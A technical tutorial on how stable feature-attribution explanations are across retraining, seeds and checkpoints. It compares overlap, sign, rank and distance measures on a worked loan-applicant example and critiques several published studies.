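1. Draw five runs from the five at random, with replacement, keeping each run's checkpoints and explainer repeats together.
2. Draw the same number of instances as in the probe set, also with replacement, and use them for every run.
3. Compute the mean overlap over all pairs of *different* runs, counting a pair twice if the draw contains it twice.
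4. Repeat this 1,000 times or more (redrawing if all five runs are the same) and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the means.

Without the third step, a run drawn twice would be compared with itself and get a perfect score. This would happen in two of the ten pairs on average, so if the true overlap were 60%, the resampled means would centre on 68%.

Sellam and colleagues' proof does not cover this adaptation, and with five runs the interval is rough and probably too narrow. It is also useful to recompute the average leaving out one run at a time. For the sparse autoencoder, this gives averages from 0.874 to 0.907.

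Smaller differences between variants take more runs to detect. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) explains neural networks that plan delivery routes, using four seeds and six pairs for each variant. With so few runs, agreement rates of 50% and 52% on the top-ranked item are indistinguishable. Agreement on the most important family of features ranged from about 63% for some variants to over 95% for others, and a gap that wide is much more likely to be real.

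Apicella and colleagues chose to use 100 models after checking how much their estimate of the share of models with near-best accuracy varied. The estimate's typical standard deviation fell from 0.097 with 10 models to 0.046 with 50 and 0.032 with 100. They caution that 100 may not be enough for other measures, and they did not run this check on explanation overlap.

### A worked design

Suppose the lender wants to know how training length and seeds affect its explanations. It trains five runs of 80 epochs and saves checkpoints at epochs 20, 40, 60 and 80, which gives 20 predictors. It then explains 200 held-out applicants with each predictor, using the same three explainer seeds throughout:

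$$5 \text{ seeds} \times 4 \text{ lengths} \times 200 \text{ instances} \times 3 \text{ repeats} = 12{,}000 \text{ explanations}$$

The same explanations serve three comparisons.

| What changes | Pairs to compare for each applicant |
|---|---|
| Training length, between neighbouring checkpoints | 5 runs × 3 steps = 15 pairs of predictors |
| Training seed, at the same length | 4 lengths × 10 pairs = 40 pairs of predictors |
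| Explainer seed, on the same predictor | 20 predictors × 3 pairs = 60 pairs of repeats |

To study separate runs of each length, the lender would need 20 training runs. That raises the total from 400 to 1,000 epochs but doesn't change the number of explanations.

Explaining a model's predictions can easily take more computing time than training the model. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 loan records once with SHAP, or about 9.6 seconds per record. At that speed, the 12,000 explanations would take about 32 hours. Input gradients need no repeats, so 4,000 explanations would be enough, and each takes far less time to compute.

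Large language models are hard to retrain because each run takes so much computation. Each of Sellam and colleagues' BERT runs took about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips. They have published all 25 finished models, along with 28 intermediate checkpoints for each of five runs, so others can compare seeds and training lengths without repeating that work. BERT usually needs fine-tuning before it can do a particular task, and fine-tuning has its own seed, which also has to be controlled.

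If the lender can compute 2,400 more explanations, it could add 40 applicants or a sixth run. The extra applicants would not reduce the uncertainty from having only five runs. A sixth run requires another 80 epochs of training, but it raises the number of pairs at each length from 10 to 15 and makes the results less dependent on any one run.

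## Measuring how much two explanations overlap

After explaining the same applicants with every predictor, the lender needs to measure how similar two explanations are. Many formulas do this, and they can give very different results for the same pair. In an invented example, the predictor uses 20 features, and the lender compares the top-10 lists for one refused applicant before and after retraining. A plus sign means that the feature pushed towards refusal, and a minus sign that it pushed towards approval.

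| Rank | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income (+) | Credit score (+) |
| 2 | Credit score (+) | Income (+) |
| 3 | Debt (+) | Debt (+) |
| 4 | Savings (−) | Missed payments (+) |
| 5 | Missed payments (+) | Savings (−) |
| 6 | Loan size (+) | Loan size (−) |
| 7 | Job tenure (−) | Rent (+) |
| 8 | Open cards (+) | Job tenure (−) |
| 9 | Account age (−) | Open cards (+) |
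| 10 | Recent applications (+) | Loan term (+) |

Eight features appear in both lists. Rent and loan term replaced account age and recent applications. Income and credit score swapped places at the top, and loan size now counts in the applicant's favour.

### Counting shared features

Write $A$ and $B$ for the two sets of top-k features and $r$ for the number they share. Li and colleagues averaged $r$ itself. Dividing it by the length of the lists gives the share of common features, which Krishna and colleagues call feature agreement. The Jaccard index divides $r$ by the number of different features in the two lists combined:

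$$\text{share} = \frac{r}{k} = \frac{8}{10} = 0.8 \qquad\qquad J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{r}{2k - r} = \frac{8}{12} \approx 0.67$$

For a single pair of equally long lists, the Jaccard index can be calculated from the share of items they have in common, so it adds no information. But it is lower than the share unless the lists are identical or have nothing in common, so a Jaccard index of 0.67 in one paper and a share of 0.8 in another can describe the same result.

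Neither measure depends on the order of the features, their signs or the size of their scores. A feature that falls from first place to tenth still counts as shared, but one that falls from tenth to eleventh counts as lost, even if its score hardly changed.

Plain overlap also treats any two features as completely different. Suppose the lender records both monthly and annual income. If retraining replaces one with the other in the list, the overlap falls by one although the reason is the same. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compares measures that allow for such near-duplicates, using all 16,384 pairs of subsets of seven features. These measures need a table of how similar each pair of features is, and someone has to decide what counts as similar.

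### Signs and order

Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 19 called the sign of a feature's contribution another critical piece of information. One had seen an explanation in which bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial and another in which it counted against. *Sign agreement* therefore counts a shared feature only if its sign is the same in both lists. With $\phi_j$ and $\phi'_j$ for feature $j$'s scores before and after retraining, it is

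$$\text{SA} = \frac{1}{k}\,\big|\{\,j \in A \cap B : \operatorname{sign}\phi_j = \operatorname{sign}\phi'_j\,\}\big|$$

In the example, loan size fails this test, so sign agreement is 0.7. Meyer and colleagues also use two all-or-nothing measures, which give each instance either 1 or 0:

$$\text{SSA} = \mathbf{1}\big[A = B \text{ and } \operatorname{sign}\phi_j = \operatorname{sign}\phi'_j \text{ for all } j \in A\big]$$

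$$\text{CDC} = \mathbf{1}\big[\operatorname{sign}\phi_j = \operatorname{sign}\phi'_j \text{ for all } j \in A \cup B\big]$$

*Signed-set agreement* (SSA) requires both lists to contain the same features with the same signs. *Consistent direction of contribution* (CDC) requires only that every feature in either list keeps its sign, even if it has dropped out of the other list. Loan size changes sign in the example, so both measures are 0. If it had kept its sign, CDC could be 1, but SSA would still be 0 because the lists contain different features. CDC can even be 1 for two lists that share no features.

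The choice of measure matters a lot. In one of Meyer and colleagues' comparisons, which used top-3 lists of input gradients on loan data, CDC averaged 0.88, sign agreement 0.51 and SSA 0.07. Most applicants' top features kept their direction after retraining, but very few applicants kept the same three features.

None of these measures takes the order of the features into account, which 18 of the 25 data scientists said they consider very carefully. Krishna and colleagues' *rank agreement* counts a shared feature only if it has exactly the same position in both lists. Debt and loan size do, so the score is 0.2. This test is harsh because if a new feature enters at the top and pushes the others down by one place, rank agreement drops to 0 even though the lists still share nine of their ten features.

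Spearman's rank correlation is more forgiving. It ranks a chosen set of $m$ features in each explanation and takes the difference $d_j$ between each feature's two ranks. If there are no ties,

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{m(m^2 - 1)}$$

Spearman's rank correlation, $r_s$, ranges from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for the same order. Of the eight shared features in the example, four have moved by one place relative to the others, so $r_s = 1 - 24/504 \approx 0.95$. This value leaves out the four features that appear in only one of the two explanations. It also treats every swap of neighbours alike, so the swap that changed the main reason for the refusal lowers $r_s$ no more than a swap at the bottom would. Ranking all the features would include the missing four, but it can give too much weight to unimportant ones. If only 20 of 1,000 genes matter, $r_s$ depends mostly on the order of the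 other 980, whose scores are all close to zero.

*Rank-biased overlap* gives the top of the list more weight. Let $A_\ell$ be the share of features that the two lists have in common down to rank $\ell$. The measure averages these shares with weights that shrink by a factor $p$ at each step:

$$\text{RBO} = (1 - p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} p^{\,\ell-1} A_\ell + p^{L} A_L$$

$L$ is the depth of the comparison, and the final term assumes that the overlap at that depth would continue further down. These are the overlaps in the example:

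| Depth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared features | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 |

With $p = 0.9$, the score is about 0.79. The swap of income and credit score accounts for 0.10 of the shortfall from 1. In two otherwise identical lists, swapping the ninth and tenth features would lower the score by less than 0.005.

Hwang and colleagues apply the formula to complete rankings of $n$ features, with $p = 1 - 1/n$. Complete rankings contain the same features, so they always overlap completely at full depth, and the score stays well above zero. Even exactly opposite rankings of ten features score 0.51, which is easy to mistake for moderate agreement.

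### What chance alone would produce

Two random lists also overlap. To find out by how much, keep list $A$ fixed and draw the $k$ features of list $B$ at random from $n$ candidates. Each feature in $A$ has a probability of $k/n$ of being in $B$ as well, and there are $k$ such features, so the expected overlap is

$$k \times \frac{k}{n} = \frac{k^2}{n}$$

With ten features out of 20, chance overlap is 5. Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection* (2007), derives this for algorithms that choose which features a model should use, and corrects the observed overlap accordingly:

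$$I = \frac{r - k^2/n}{k - k^2/n}$$

The result is 1 for identical lists and averages 0 for random ones. Negative values mean less overlap than expected by chance. The lender's eight shared features out of ten give $(8 - 5)/(10 - 5) = 0.6$. With 1,000 candidate features, the same overlap would give $(8 - 0.1)/(10 - 0.1) \approx 0.80$.

Longer lists of features tend to look more stable when the score isn't corrected for chance overlap. Kuncheva generated ten random rankings of ten features and compared the top features in each. The average Jaccard index rose as the lists got longer, while the corrected score stayed around zero. Random lists of nine features out of ten have an average Jaccard index of 0.82.

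Chance overlap also affects published results. Krishna and colleagues compare top-5 lists on a criminal-justice data set with only seven features. Two such lists must share at least three features, and random ones share 3.6 on average, or 0.71 of the list. The researchers found that different explainers tended to score slightly higher on feature agreement than on most of their other measures, partly because even random lists overlap this much.

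*An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) describes Kuncheva's score and the Jaccard index as apparently the most widely accepted measures for top-k lists. Kuncheva's score requires lists of equal length, though, and some explainers return more features for one predictor than for another. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, extend it to lists of any length from any number of runs $M$:

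$$\hat\Phi = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{f} s_f^2}{\frac{\bar k}{n}\left(1 - \frac{\bar k}{n}\right)}, \qquad s_f^2 = \frac{M}{M-1}\,\hat p_f\,(1 - \hat p_f)$$

Here $\hat p_f$ is the share of runs whose list includes feature $f$, and $\bar k$ is the average length of a list. A feature that appears in every list or in none adds nothing to the sum. In the lender's example, four features appear in only one of the two lists, so each has $s_f^2 = 0.5$. The numerator is 2/20 = 0.1, the denominator is 0.25, and the score is again 0.6.

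Nogueira and colleagues show that this formula is equivalent to Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement between human raters, and adopt a scale from research on rater agreement. Scores above 0.75 count as excellent and scores below 0.40 as poor. On this scale, an overlap of eight features out of ten is excellent with 1,000 candidate features but only "intermediate to good" with 20.

Li and colleagues report an average overlap of 1.058 for ExplaiNE. This is much harder to interpret than an overlap of 8 because it could be close to chance. The table assumes lists of ten edges.

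| Candidate edges | Chance overlap | Corrected score for 8 shared | Corrected score for 1.058 shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.00 | 0.60 | −0.79 |
| 95 | 1.05 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| 300 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 3,000 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

With about 95 candidates, ExplaiNE's lists would overlap no more than random lists. With 3,000, they would overlap about 30 times as much as random lists but would still have very little in common. If ExplaiNE chose only among edges attached directly to the cell line or the drug, it would have a few hundred candidates on average, and an overlap of 1.058 would probably be somewhat better than chance. The gap between ExplaiNE and the other two explainers remains wide in every row with at least 95 candidates.

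Researchers should calculate chance overlap for each prediction and publish the candidate counts, because some predictions have far more candidates than others and an average count isn't enough for the correction. Li and colleagues count between 10 and 1,009 edges in the reference explanations for a third of their predictions, but more than 10,000 for 16 others. Suppose half the predictions have 20 candidates and half have 1,980. The average is 1,000, which gives a chance overlap of 0.1. But the chance overlap is 5 for the first half and 0.05 for the second, so the true average is about 2.5.

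Two lists can also overlap more than random lists would because most predictors have some features that matter for nearly everyone and others that matter for hardly anyone. The lender can check this by comparing the lists of different applicants from the same predictor. If those typically share seven features out of ten, an overlap of eight for the same applicant after retraining is only slightly better than the overlap between two different applicants.

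### What an average can hide

As with ExplaiNE's score, very different outcomes can share an average overlap of 8 out of 10. The average Jaccard index distinguishes some of them, but it can make an uneven outcome look slightly more stable. It is 0.67 if every applicant keeps eight features and 0.71 if half keep ten and half keep six. A histogram of the overlaps shows the difference directly. If there is only room for a few numbers, it helps to report the share of applicants below some minimum overlap alongside the average.

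With more than two runs, the amount of disagreement also depends on whether the researcher counts people or pairs of runs. Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP five times on one trained neural network, with a different background sample each time, for 9,000 loan records from the Give Me Some Credit data set. The top feature differed in 42.9% of the comparisons between two runs, which is the risk that one rerun changes a person's main reason. But for 67.7% of the people, the top feature was not the same in all five runs.

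The length of the list can also change the result. In the lender's example, the share of common features is 0 for top-1 lists, 1 for top-2, 0.75 for top-4 and 1 again for top-5. Hwang and colleagues varied the list length, k, on the German Credit data with the same type of network. The top-2 sets differed in 14.3% of comparisons, the top-3 sets in 25.9%, the top-4 sets in 35.8% and the top-5 sets in 45.7%. Longer lists give two runs more opportunities to differ, so a measure that counts only identical sets as agreement tends to fall as k grows. But longer lists also increase the share of features expected to match by chance.

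It is best to fix k in advance at the number of features users will see. Results for a few other values show whether the conclusion depends on k.

### Euclidean distance and the size of the scores

The measures so far discard the size of the scores. Euclidean distance uses it:

$$\|\phi - \phi'\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{j}(\phi_j - \phi'_j)^2}$$

Euclidean distance and a comparison of rankings can lead to opposite conclusions about how much an explanation has changed. Suppose income's score falls from 0.21 to 0.20 and credit score's rises from 0.20 to 0.21, with everything else unchanged. The distance is only 0.014, but the main reason changes from income to credit score. If the two scores instead fall from 0.40 and 0.20 to 0.30 and 0.15, the order stays the same, but the distance is 0.11, about eight times as large.

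If every score in both explanations becomes ten times smaller, the Euclidean distance between them does too, while measures based on ranks or signs stay the same. A training method that shrinks the scores can therefore look better than it is. Meyer and colleagues found that the average distance between input gradients after retraining fell from 0.295 to 0.003 when they used strong weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero. Smaller weights tend to produce smaller gradients, so shrinkage may explain part of this drop. It can't explain all of the improvement, because sign agreement also improved with weight decay. Dividing each explanation's scores by their Euclidean norm before comparing explanations removes the effect of scale.

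SHAP scores are less prone to uniform shrinkage because they must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output. They can all shrink by the same factor only if the prediction moves closer to that average.

### Random models as a reference

A distance of 0.05 is hard to interpret without a reference. The overlap expected by chance provides one for top-k lists, but Hwang and colleagues consider completely random sets unrealistic and also want a reference for Euclidean distance. They use two random models for the comparison.

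The *Dirichlet* model is for Euclidean distance. It takes a fixed total of 0.4, about the average total in their data, and divides it among the $n$ features at random. A leading group of $g$ features, about a third of them, gets a fraction $\rho$ of the total on average. A concentration parameter $\kappa$ controls how far each draw strays from the average division. The reference distance is the typical (root-mean-square) distance between two independent draws:

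$$d_{\text{ref}} = T\sqrt{\frac{2\,\big(1 - \sum_j m_j^2\big)}{\kappa + 1}}$$

Here $T$ is the total and $m_j$ is feature $j$'s average share of it, which is $\rho/g$ inside the leading group and $(1-\rho)/(n-g)$ outside it. Hwang and colleagues try $\rho$ from 0.6 to 0.8 and $\kappa$ from 5 to 15, and use the smallest result as their threshold, which is about 0.125 for ten features.

The *Mallows* model is for rankings. It starts from a central ranking $\pi_0$ and makes other rankings less likely the more they differ from it:

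$$P(\pi) = \frac{q^{\,D(\pi,\,\pi_0)}}{Z}$$

$D$ is the number of pairs of features that are in opposite order in the two rankings, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With $q = 0.4$, each additional reversed pair makes a ranking 0.4 times as likely. For each of $q$ = 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, Hwang and colleagues draw 20,000 pairs of rankings around the same centre and calculate the average distance between them. They again use the smallest average as the threshold.

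They then compared repeated SHAP runs on the same trained predictor. In their main comparisons, which used 100 background rows, the share of Euclidean distances above the threshold rounded to 0% for every data set and type of model. The top-3 lists were much less stable. For the neural network, they crossed their threshold in 24% of comparisons on census income data, 28% on German Credit, 30% on diabetes data and 49% on Give Me Some Credit. The top feature changed often enough on Give Me Some Credit to show that the differences were not just swaps between third and fourth place.

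However, the thresholds partly explain the contrast between 0% and 49%. Two top-3 lists that differ by one feature have a Jaccard distance ($1 - J$) of 0.5, and the threshold on German Credit is about 0.3, so any change in the set crosses it. The Euclidean threshold is much harder to reach because it comes from two independent divisions of the total, and it uses the same total for every applicant. If an applicant's absolute scores add up to 0.06 in each explanation, the distance between the explanations can't exceed 0.12, even if every score changes sign, so with ten features that applicant could never cross the threshold.

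Hwang and colleagues call their reference models "pragmatic yardsticks". They chose the models' parameters to roughly match the variation they saw in real SHAP scores, so an explanation that crosses a threshold varied more than a typical one, but not necessarily too much.

Their main point holds despite these objections because it doesn't depend on a threshold. Two explanations can be separated by a small Euclidean distance and still have different main reasons, as often happened on Give Me Some Credit. These comparisons kept the predictor fixed, but the same arithmetic applies after retraining.

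Rankings can also exaggerate differences between explanations. If income and credit score have almost equal scores, a swap in their ranks makes little difference to an applicant who could improve either one. Reporting the gap between the scores alongside the change in rank lets readers tell a near-tie from a real reversal.

### Comparing each explanation with the average

The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of runs. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert, in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, explain 100 about equally accurate language models that classify French newspaper articles as information or opinion. That makes 4,950 pairs for each article. They instead average the models' word scores and correlate each model's explanation with this mean, which takes only 100 correlations:

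$$c_s = \operatorname{corr}\left(a_s,\; \bar a_{-s}\right)$$

Here $a_s$ holds model $s$'s scores for all the words, and $\bar a_{-s}$ is the mean over 90 other models. Including model $s$ in that mean would partly correlate its explanation with itself. To average the correlations, Bogaert and colleagues convert each correlation $c$ to $z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+c}{1-c}$, which is closer to normally distributed. They take the mean and a confidence interval on that scale and convert them back.

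They had previously used a signal-to-noise ratio, which divides the variance of the mean scores across words by the average variance of each word's score across models. A small example shows why they changed their minds. Suppose two models give four words the scores (5, 4, 3, 2) and (3, 2, 1, 0). Both agree perfectly on the pattern, and each has a correlation of 1 with their mean, (4, 3, 2, 1). Now let the models exchange their scores for the second and fourth words, giving (5, 2, 3, 0) and (3, 4, 1, 2). The mean and the variance of each word are the same as before, so the signal-to-noise ratio is too. But the models now disagree about the pattern, and the correlations with the mean fall to 0.87 and 0.60. (With only two models, this example keeps each one in the mean.)

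Correlation, by contrast, can miss differences in the size of scores, because it stays the same if a model's scores all rise by the same amount or all double. The mean can also mislead if the models fall into groups. If half of them rely on income and half on credit score, the mean gives both features a middling score, which describes none of the models. Bogaert and colleagues raise the possibility of such groups but leave it open. They recommend correlation for comparing many texts and settings, and box plots of each word's scores for examining a single text.

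### Images

For images, counting shared pixels makes little sense, since a highlight that moves by a few pixels still marks the same part of the picture. Krishna and colleagues therefore apply top-k measures only to larger patches of an image. Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, compare whole maps of pixel scores with structural similarity, which they chose because it reflects human perception:

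$$\text{SSIM}(M, M') = \frac{(2\mu\mu' + C_1)(2\sigma_{MM'} + C_2)}{(\mu^2 + \mu'^2 + C_1)(\sigma^2 + \sigma'^2 + C_2)}$$

$\mu$ and $\mu'$ are the average scores of the two maps, $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma'^2$ are their variances, and $\sigma_{MM'}$ is their covariance. The first factors in the numerator and denominator compare overall brightness, and the second factors compare the patterns. Daroya and colleagues used the measure on checkpoints from the same training run, among other things, and got similar results with ordinary correlation.

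The constants $C_1 = 0.01$ and $C_2 = 0.03$ prevent division by very small numbers, but they also make faint maps score as similar. If two maps have the same average, variances of 0.001 each and no correlation, the score is 0.03/0.032, or about 0.94. If the formula uses statistics for the whole map, as written here, a highlight that moves to the next object scores the same as one that moves to the opposite corner, provided the old and new highlights don't overlap.

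### Which measures to report

| Purpose | Main measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Checking whether people's stated reasons survive an update | Sign agreement at the k that people see | Share of people whose main reason changed |
| Comparing explainers, data sets or papers | Chance-corrected overlap | k, candidates per instance and a histogram of overlaps |
| Checking a ranking in which the top matters most | Rank-biased overlap | $p$, the depth and the score for random rankings |
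| Checking scores that someone will use as numbers | Euclidean distance, with and without rescaling | A measure based on ranks |
| Comparing many seeds or texts | Correlation with the mean explanation | Box plots for a few individual texts |
| Comparing image maps | Structural similarity | Overlap of the most important patches |

For a single person, a list of the features that recur across runs is more useful than any of these averages. Hwang and colleagues count how many of five runs rank each feature in the top three, and call the features that appear there in at least four runs the "stable core". The median applicant in the German Credit data has a stable core of three features. Alice, whose two SHAP runs had no top feature in common, has none, even though her predicted probability of being a bad credit risk is 94%. The lender could make the same count over five retrained predictors and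 give applicants only the reasons in their stable core.

Whatever the purpose, the lender should choose its main measure before it sees the results. Nogueira and colleagues found at least 15 stability measures in the literature on feature selection, and warn that researchers may, perhaps unintentionally, favour whichever makes their method look most stable. Publishing the full attributions lets other people calculate the measures the lender didn't choose.

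## How overlap changes as training goes on

The drug-response test compared only two training lengths. A researcher has to explain the same instances at many points in training to find a trend. Comparing neighbouring checkpoints of a single run shows whether its explanations become more stable. To find out whether longer training leads different models to similar explanations, the researcher has to compare separate runs at each training length.

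Overlap can rise or fall as training goes on. Suppose the lender trains two networks from the same starting weights on slightly different data, and compares their top-10 lists for the same applicants.

| Epoch | Features shared with the same run 10 epochs earlier | Features shared between the two runs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 8 |
| 40 | 8 | 6 |
| 80 | 9 | 5 |

By epoch 80, each network's explanations have almost stopped changing, but the two networks' explanations list different features. A reader who looked only at the middle column would wrongly conclude that training had made the explanations reliable. If a lender switched from one network to the other, half of the reasons listed for an applicant would change.

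### Separate runs from the same starting weights

Meyer and colleagues tracked explanations through training on HELOC, a data set of 9,871 loan applicants with 23 features each. They trained a base model, then trained ten more models from the same starting weights, each on a copy of the data with added random noise (standard deviation 0.1). After every epoch of retraining, they compared each new model's input gradients with those of the finished base model, using Euclidean distance and sign agreement on the top-5 lists.

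Training the base model for longer made explanations less stable, with larger differences between gradients and lower sign agreement. The new models best matched a base model trained for 20 epochs after about 20 epochs of their own training. They also best matched a base model trained for 60 epochs at around epoch 20, and the match got worse after that.

The second result is surprising because if the two training paths split at the start and then ran straight, tripling the length of one would move the closest point on the other about three times as far along. Meyer and colleagues conclude that the paths have already diverged so much by epoch 20 that further training only takes the models further apart. Larger gradients late in training might explain some of the growing Euclidean distance, but not the lower sign agreement.

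The experiment also varied three other settings, one at a time. The defaults were 30 epochs for the base model, a learning rate of 0.2 with no decay, and batches of 128 applicants.

| Change in training | Effect on stability | When the new models match the base model best |
|---|---|---|
| Longer base training | Lower | Around epoch 20, for base models of both 20 and 60 epochs |
| Higher learning rate | Lower | Earlier |
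| Faster decay of the learning rate | Higher | Training almost stops after about 20 epochs at the fastest decay |
| Smaller batches | Lower | Earlier |

Meyer and colleagues suggest that explanations become less stable with more epochs, larger steps and smaller batches because each gives two networks more opportunity to move away from their shared starting point. Halving the batch size, for example, doubles the number of weight updates in an epoch. Higher stability isn't always an improvement, since two untrained networks with the same starting weights would have identical explanations but neither would be useful. A lender who shortens training to keep explanations stable should check how much accuracy is lost.

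For each setting, all ten comparisons involve the same base model, and an unusual base model would affect all of them. So the direction of the results is more convincing than the exact position of the peak at epoch 20.

Models that share starting weights begin with identical explanations, so any difference has to develop during training. Models with different starting weights begin with unrelated explanations, which can become more alike as training goes on.

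*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports that overlap can rise or fall as sparse autoencoders are trained on a language model's internal activity. Here the explainer is retrained while the model it explains stays fixed. Overlap is the share of one autoencoder's features that have a near-copy in the other. Between autoencoders with different starting weights, it rose during training and reached 0.198 after about 200 million training examples. Between autoencoders with the same starting weights but a different order of training data, it fell to 0.300, which was still higher than for the pair with different starting weights.

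If predictors behave the same way, longer training makes explanations less alike for a lender who reuses the starting weights, but may not for one who picks a new seed. The worked design above, with five seeds and four training lengths, would test this.

Comparisons of overlap at different training lengths should correct for chance at every length, because the chance level can change during training. *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?* (2026) compares dictionaries of features learned with three seeds, checking which of 384 known features each dictionary recovers. After 5,000 steps, two dictionaries differed on an average of 163 features, meaning that one recovered the feature and the other missed it. After 10,000 steps the average had fallen to 142, mostly because each dictionary recovered fewer features. The share recovered had dropped from about two-thirds to between 22% and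 33%. At those rates, dictionaries that recovered features independently would differ on roughly 170 features at first and 155 later.

### Drift within one run

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, asks whether explanations settle down while a language model is learning a new task. The method explains the same 500 texts after every epoch of fine-tuning and measures how much the order of the important words has changed. It first makes all the scores positive and scales them to add up to 1 within each text. The drift at epoch $t$ is then

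$$D_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\,1 - r_s\big(E(f_t, x_i),\; E(f_{t-1}, x_i)\big)\Big]$$

where $n$ is the number of texts, $f_t$ is the predictor after epoch $t$, and $r_s$ is Spearman's rank correlation. Drift is 0 if every word keeps its rank, about 1 if the two orders are unrelated, and 2 if the second order reverses the first. Because all the scores are positive, a word that switches from supporting a prediction to opposing it doesn't count as a change if its rank stays the same.

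Dhayalkar fine-tuned two small language models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, for five epochs each. The tasks were to judge whether a film review is positive and whether a sentence answers a question. The explainer multiplies each word's gradient by its input value and, like a plain gradient, adds no noise of its own. Dhayalkar used three seeds for each combination of model and task.

Drift fell early in training in these runs. To summarise the curve in one number, Dhayalkar defines the *reasoning stabilization point* as the first epoch from which average drift over a short window is no higher than a threshold:

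$$\text{RSP} = \min\Big\{\,t : \frac{1}{w}\sum_{k=0}^{w-1} D_{t+k} \le \tau \Big\}, \qquad \tau = \operatorname{median}(D_2, \dots, D_T)$$

The experiments used a window $w$ of two epochs and a run length $T$ of five. The stabilization point was epoch 3 in every run, and accuracy rose by only 0.2 to 1.0 percentage points between that epoch and its peak. Dhayalkar takes this as evidence that the reasons for the models' predictions become stable early, by the time accuracy levels off.

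### Why the answer is always epoch 3

With these settings, the stabilization point is epoch 3 for any drift curve that keeps falling, however high the drift is. The table shows two invented runs.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Drift at epochs 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.12, 0.08 | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 |
| Threshold (median of the four) | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Average drift over epochs 2 and 3 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
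| Average drift over epochs 3 and 4 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Stabilization point | 3 | 3 |

Runs A and B get the same stabilization point, but only run A's explanations seem to be settling. The rank correlation between its last two epochs is 0.92. In run B it is 0.40, so the order of the important words is still changing a great deal when training ends.

If drift falls throughout a five-epoch run, the definition guarantees that the first window to meet the threshold starts at epoch 3. Drift starts at epoch 2, because the first epoch has no earlier one to compare with, so the run has four drift values. The threshold is their median, which is the average of the middle two, $D_3$ and $D_4$. The window that starts at epoch 3 averages the same two values, so it meets the threshold exactly. The window that starts at epoch 2 averages $D_3$ with the larger $D_2$, so it stays above the threshold.

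The stabilization point also moves if the run gets longer. For a falling curve, the same formula gives epoch 11 over 20 epochs and epoch 51 over 100 epochs. A model could therefore "stabilize" at epoch 3 if training stops at epoch 5, but at epoch 11 if the same run continues to epoch 20.

Dhayalkar also describes the definition in words, as the earliest epoch after which drift stays below the threshold for $w$ consecutive epochs. The formula differs slightly because it only requires the average drift to be low. Under the verbal description, epoch 3 would fail in both invented runs because its drift is above the median, and the answer for any falling five-epoch curve would be 4.

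So the 3.0 in every run adds nothing to the observation that drift fell. A median threshold is relative to the run, and at least half of any set of values lie at or below their median. A threshold fixed in advance avoids this problem. With a threshold of 0.10, run A would stabilise at epoch 4 and run B would never stabilise. Publishing the drift values would also help, because readers could then tell a drift of 0.08 from one of 0.60.

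Dhayalkar's second experiment is more informative because it doesn't depend on the threshold. It adds a marker to the start of 80% of the training texts, but not to the validation texts. The marker reveals the correct label, so the model can learn to rely on it instead of the text. The marker's share of the attribution peaked near epoch 3, while validation accuracy stayed fairly high. For example, DistilBERT still classified 88.0% of film reviews correctly at epoch 3, compared with 90.2% when trained without markers.

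This is a useful way to detect a shortcut that accuracy alone would miss. But the result conflicts with the suggestion that developers could use the stabilization point to choose a checkpoint. In this experiment, that checkpoint would be close to where the model relied most on the shortcut. Low drift would only show that the features the model relies on had stopped changing, and those features could still be the wrong ones.

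### Longer runs and later changes

Five epochs is a short run, but other studies have also found large changes early in training. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) follows a small network that sorts mathematical curves into two classes from one number per prime. After the first epoch, the map of which primes mattered looked like noise. By epoch 4 it was smooth, and the important primes increasingly lay below about 2,000. Each map averages the gradients for many curves, so individual explanations may have taken longer to stabilize.

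Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, tracked networks that forecast electricity demand, using ten seeds. At each checkpoint, they averaged the attributions over the inputs and calculated the cosine similarity between this average and the one from the previous checkpoint. The similarity is 1 if the two averages have the same proportions. Averaged over the seeds, it was between 0.80 and 0.98 for most epochs. The seeds differed most around epochs 10 to 40, and the spread narrowed substantially from about epoch 50.

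Each of the ten models is compared only with its own earlier checkpoints, so the narrowing band does not show that the models are converging on one explanation. Suppose one run gives income and credit score average attributions of 0.8 and 0.2 at every checkpoint, and another run gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Both runs get a similarity of 1, so the spread between them is zero, even though the cosine similarity between the two runs' explanations is only 0.47.

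Averaging over inputs can also hide changes within a run. If one applicant's scores change from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.8) and another's do the reverse, the average stays at (0.5, 0.5). The similarity between the averages is then 1, even though the main reason has changed for both applicants. Calculating the similarity for each applicant before averaging would reveal this.

The timing is a problem too. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss came at epoch 5 in seven of the ten runs and no later than epoch 15 in the others. A developer who chose a checkpoint in the usual way would therefore stop at least 35 epochs before the calm period began. Sengupta and colleagues propose using explanation stability to choose between checkpoints with similar losses. In six of the ten runs, this led to the same checkpoint as choosing by loss alone. (The paper's text puts it at seven, but its list of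 runs shows six.)

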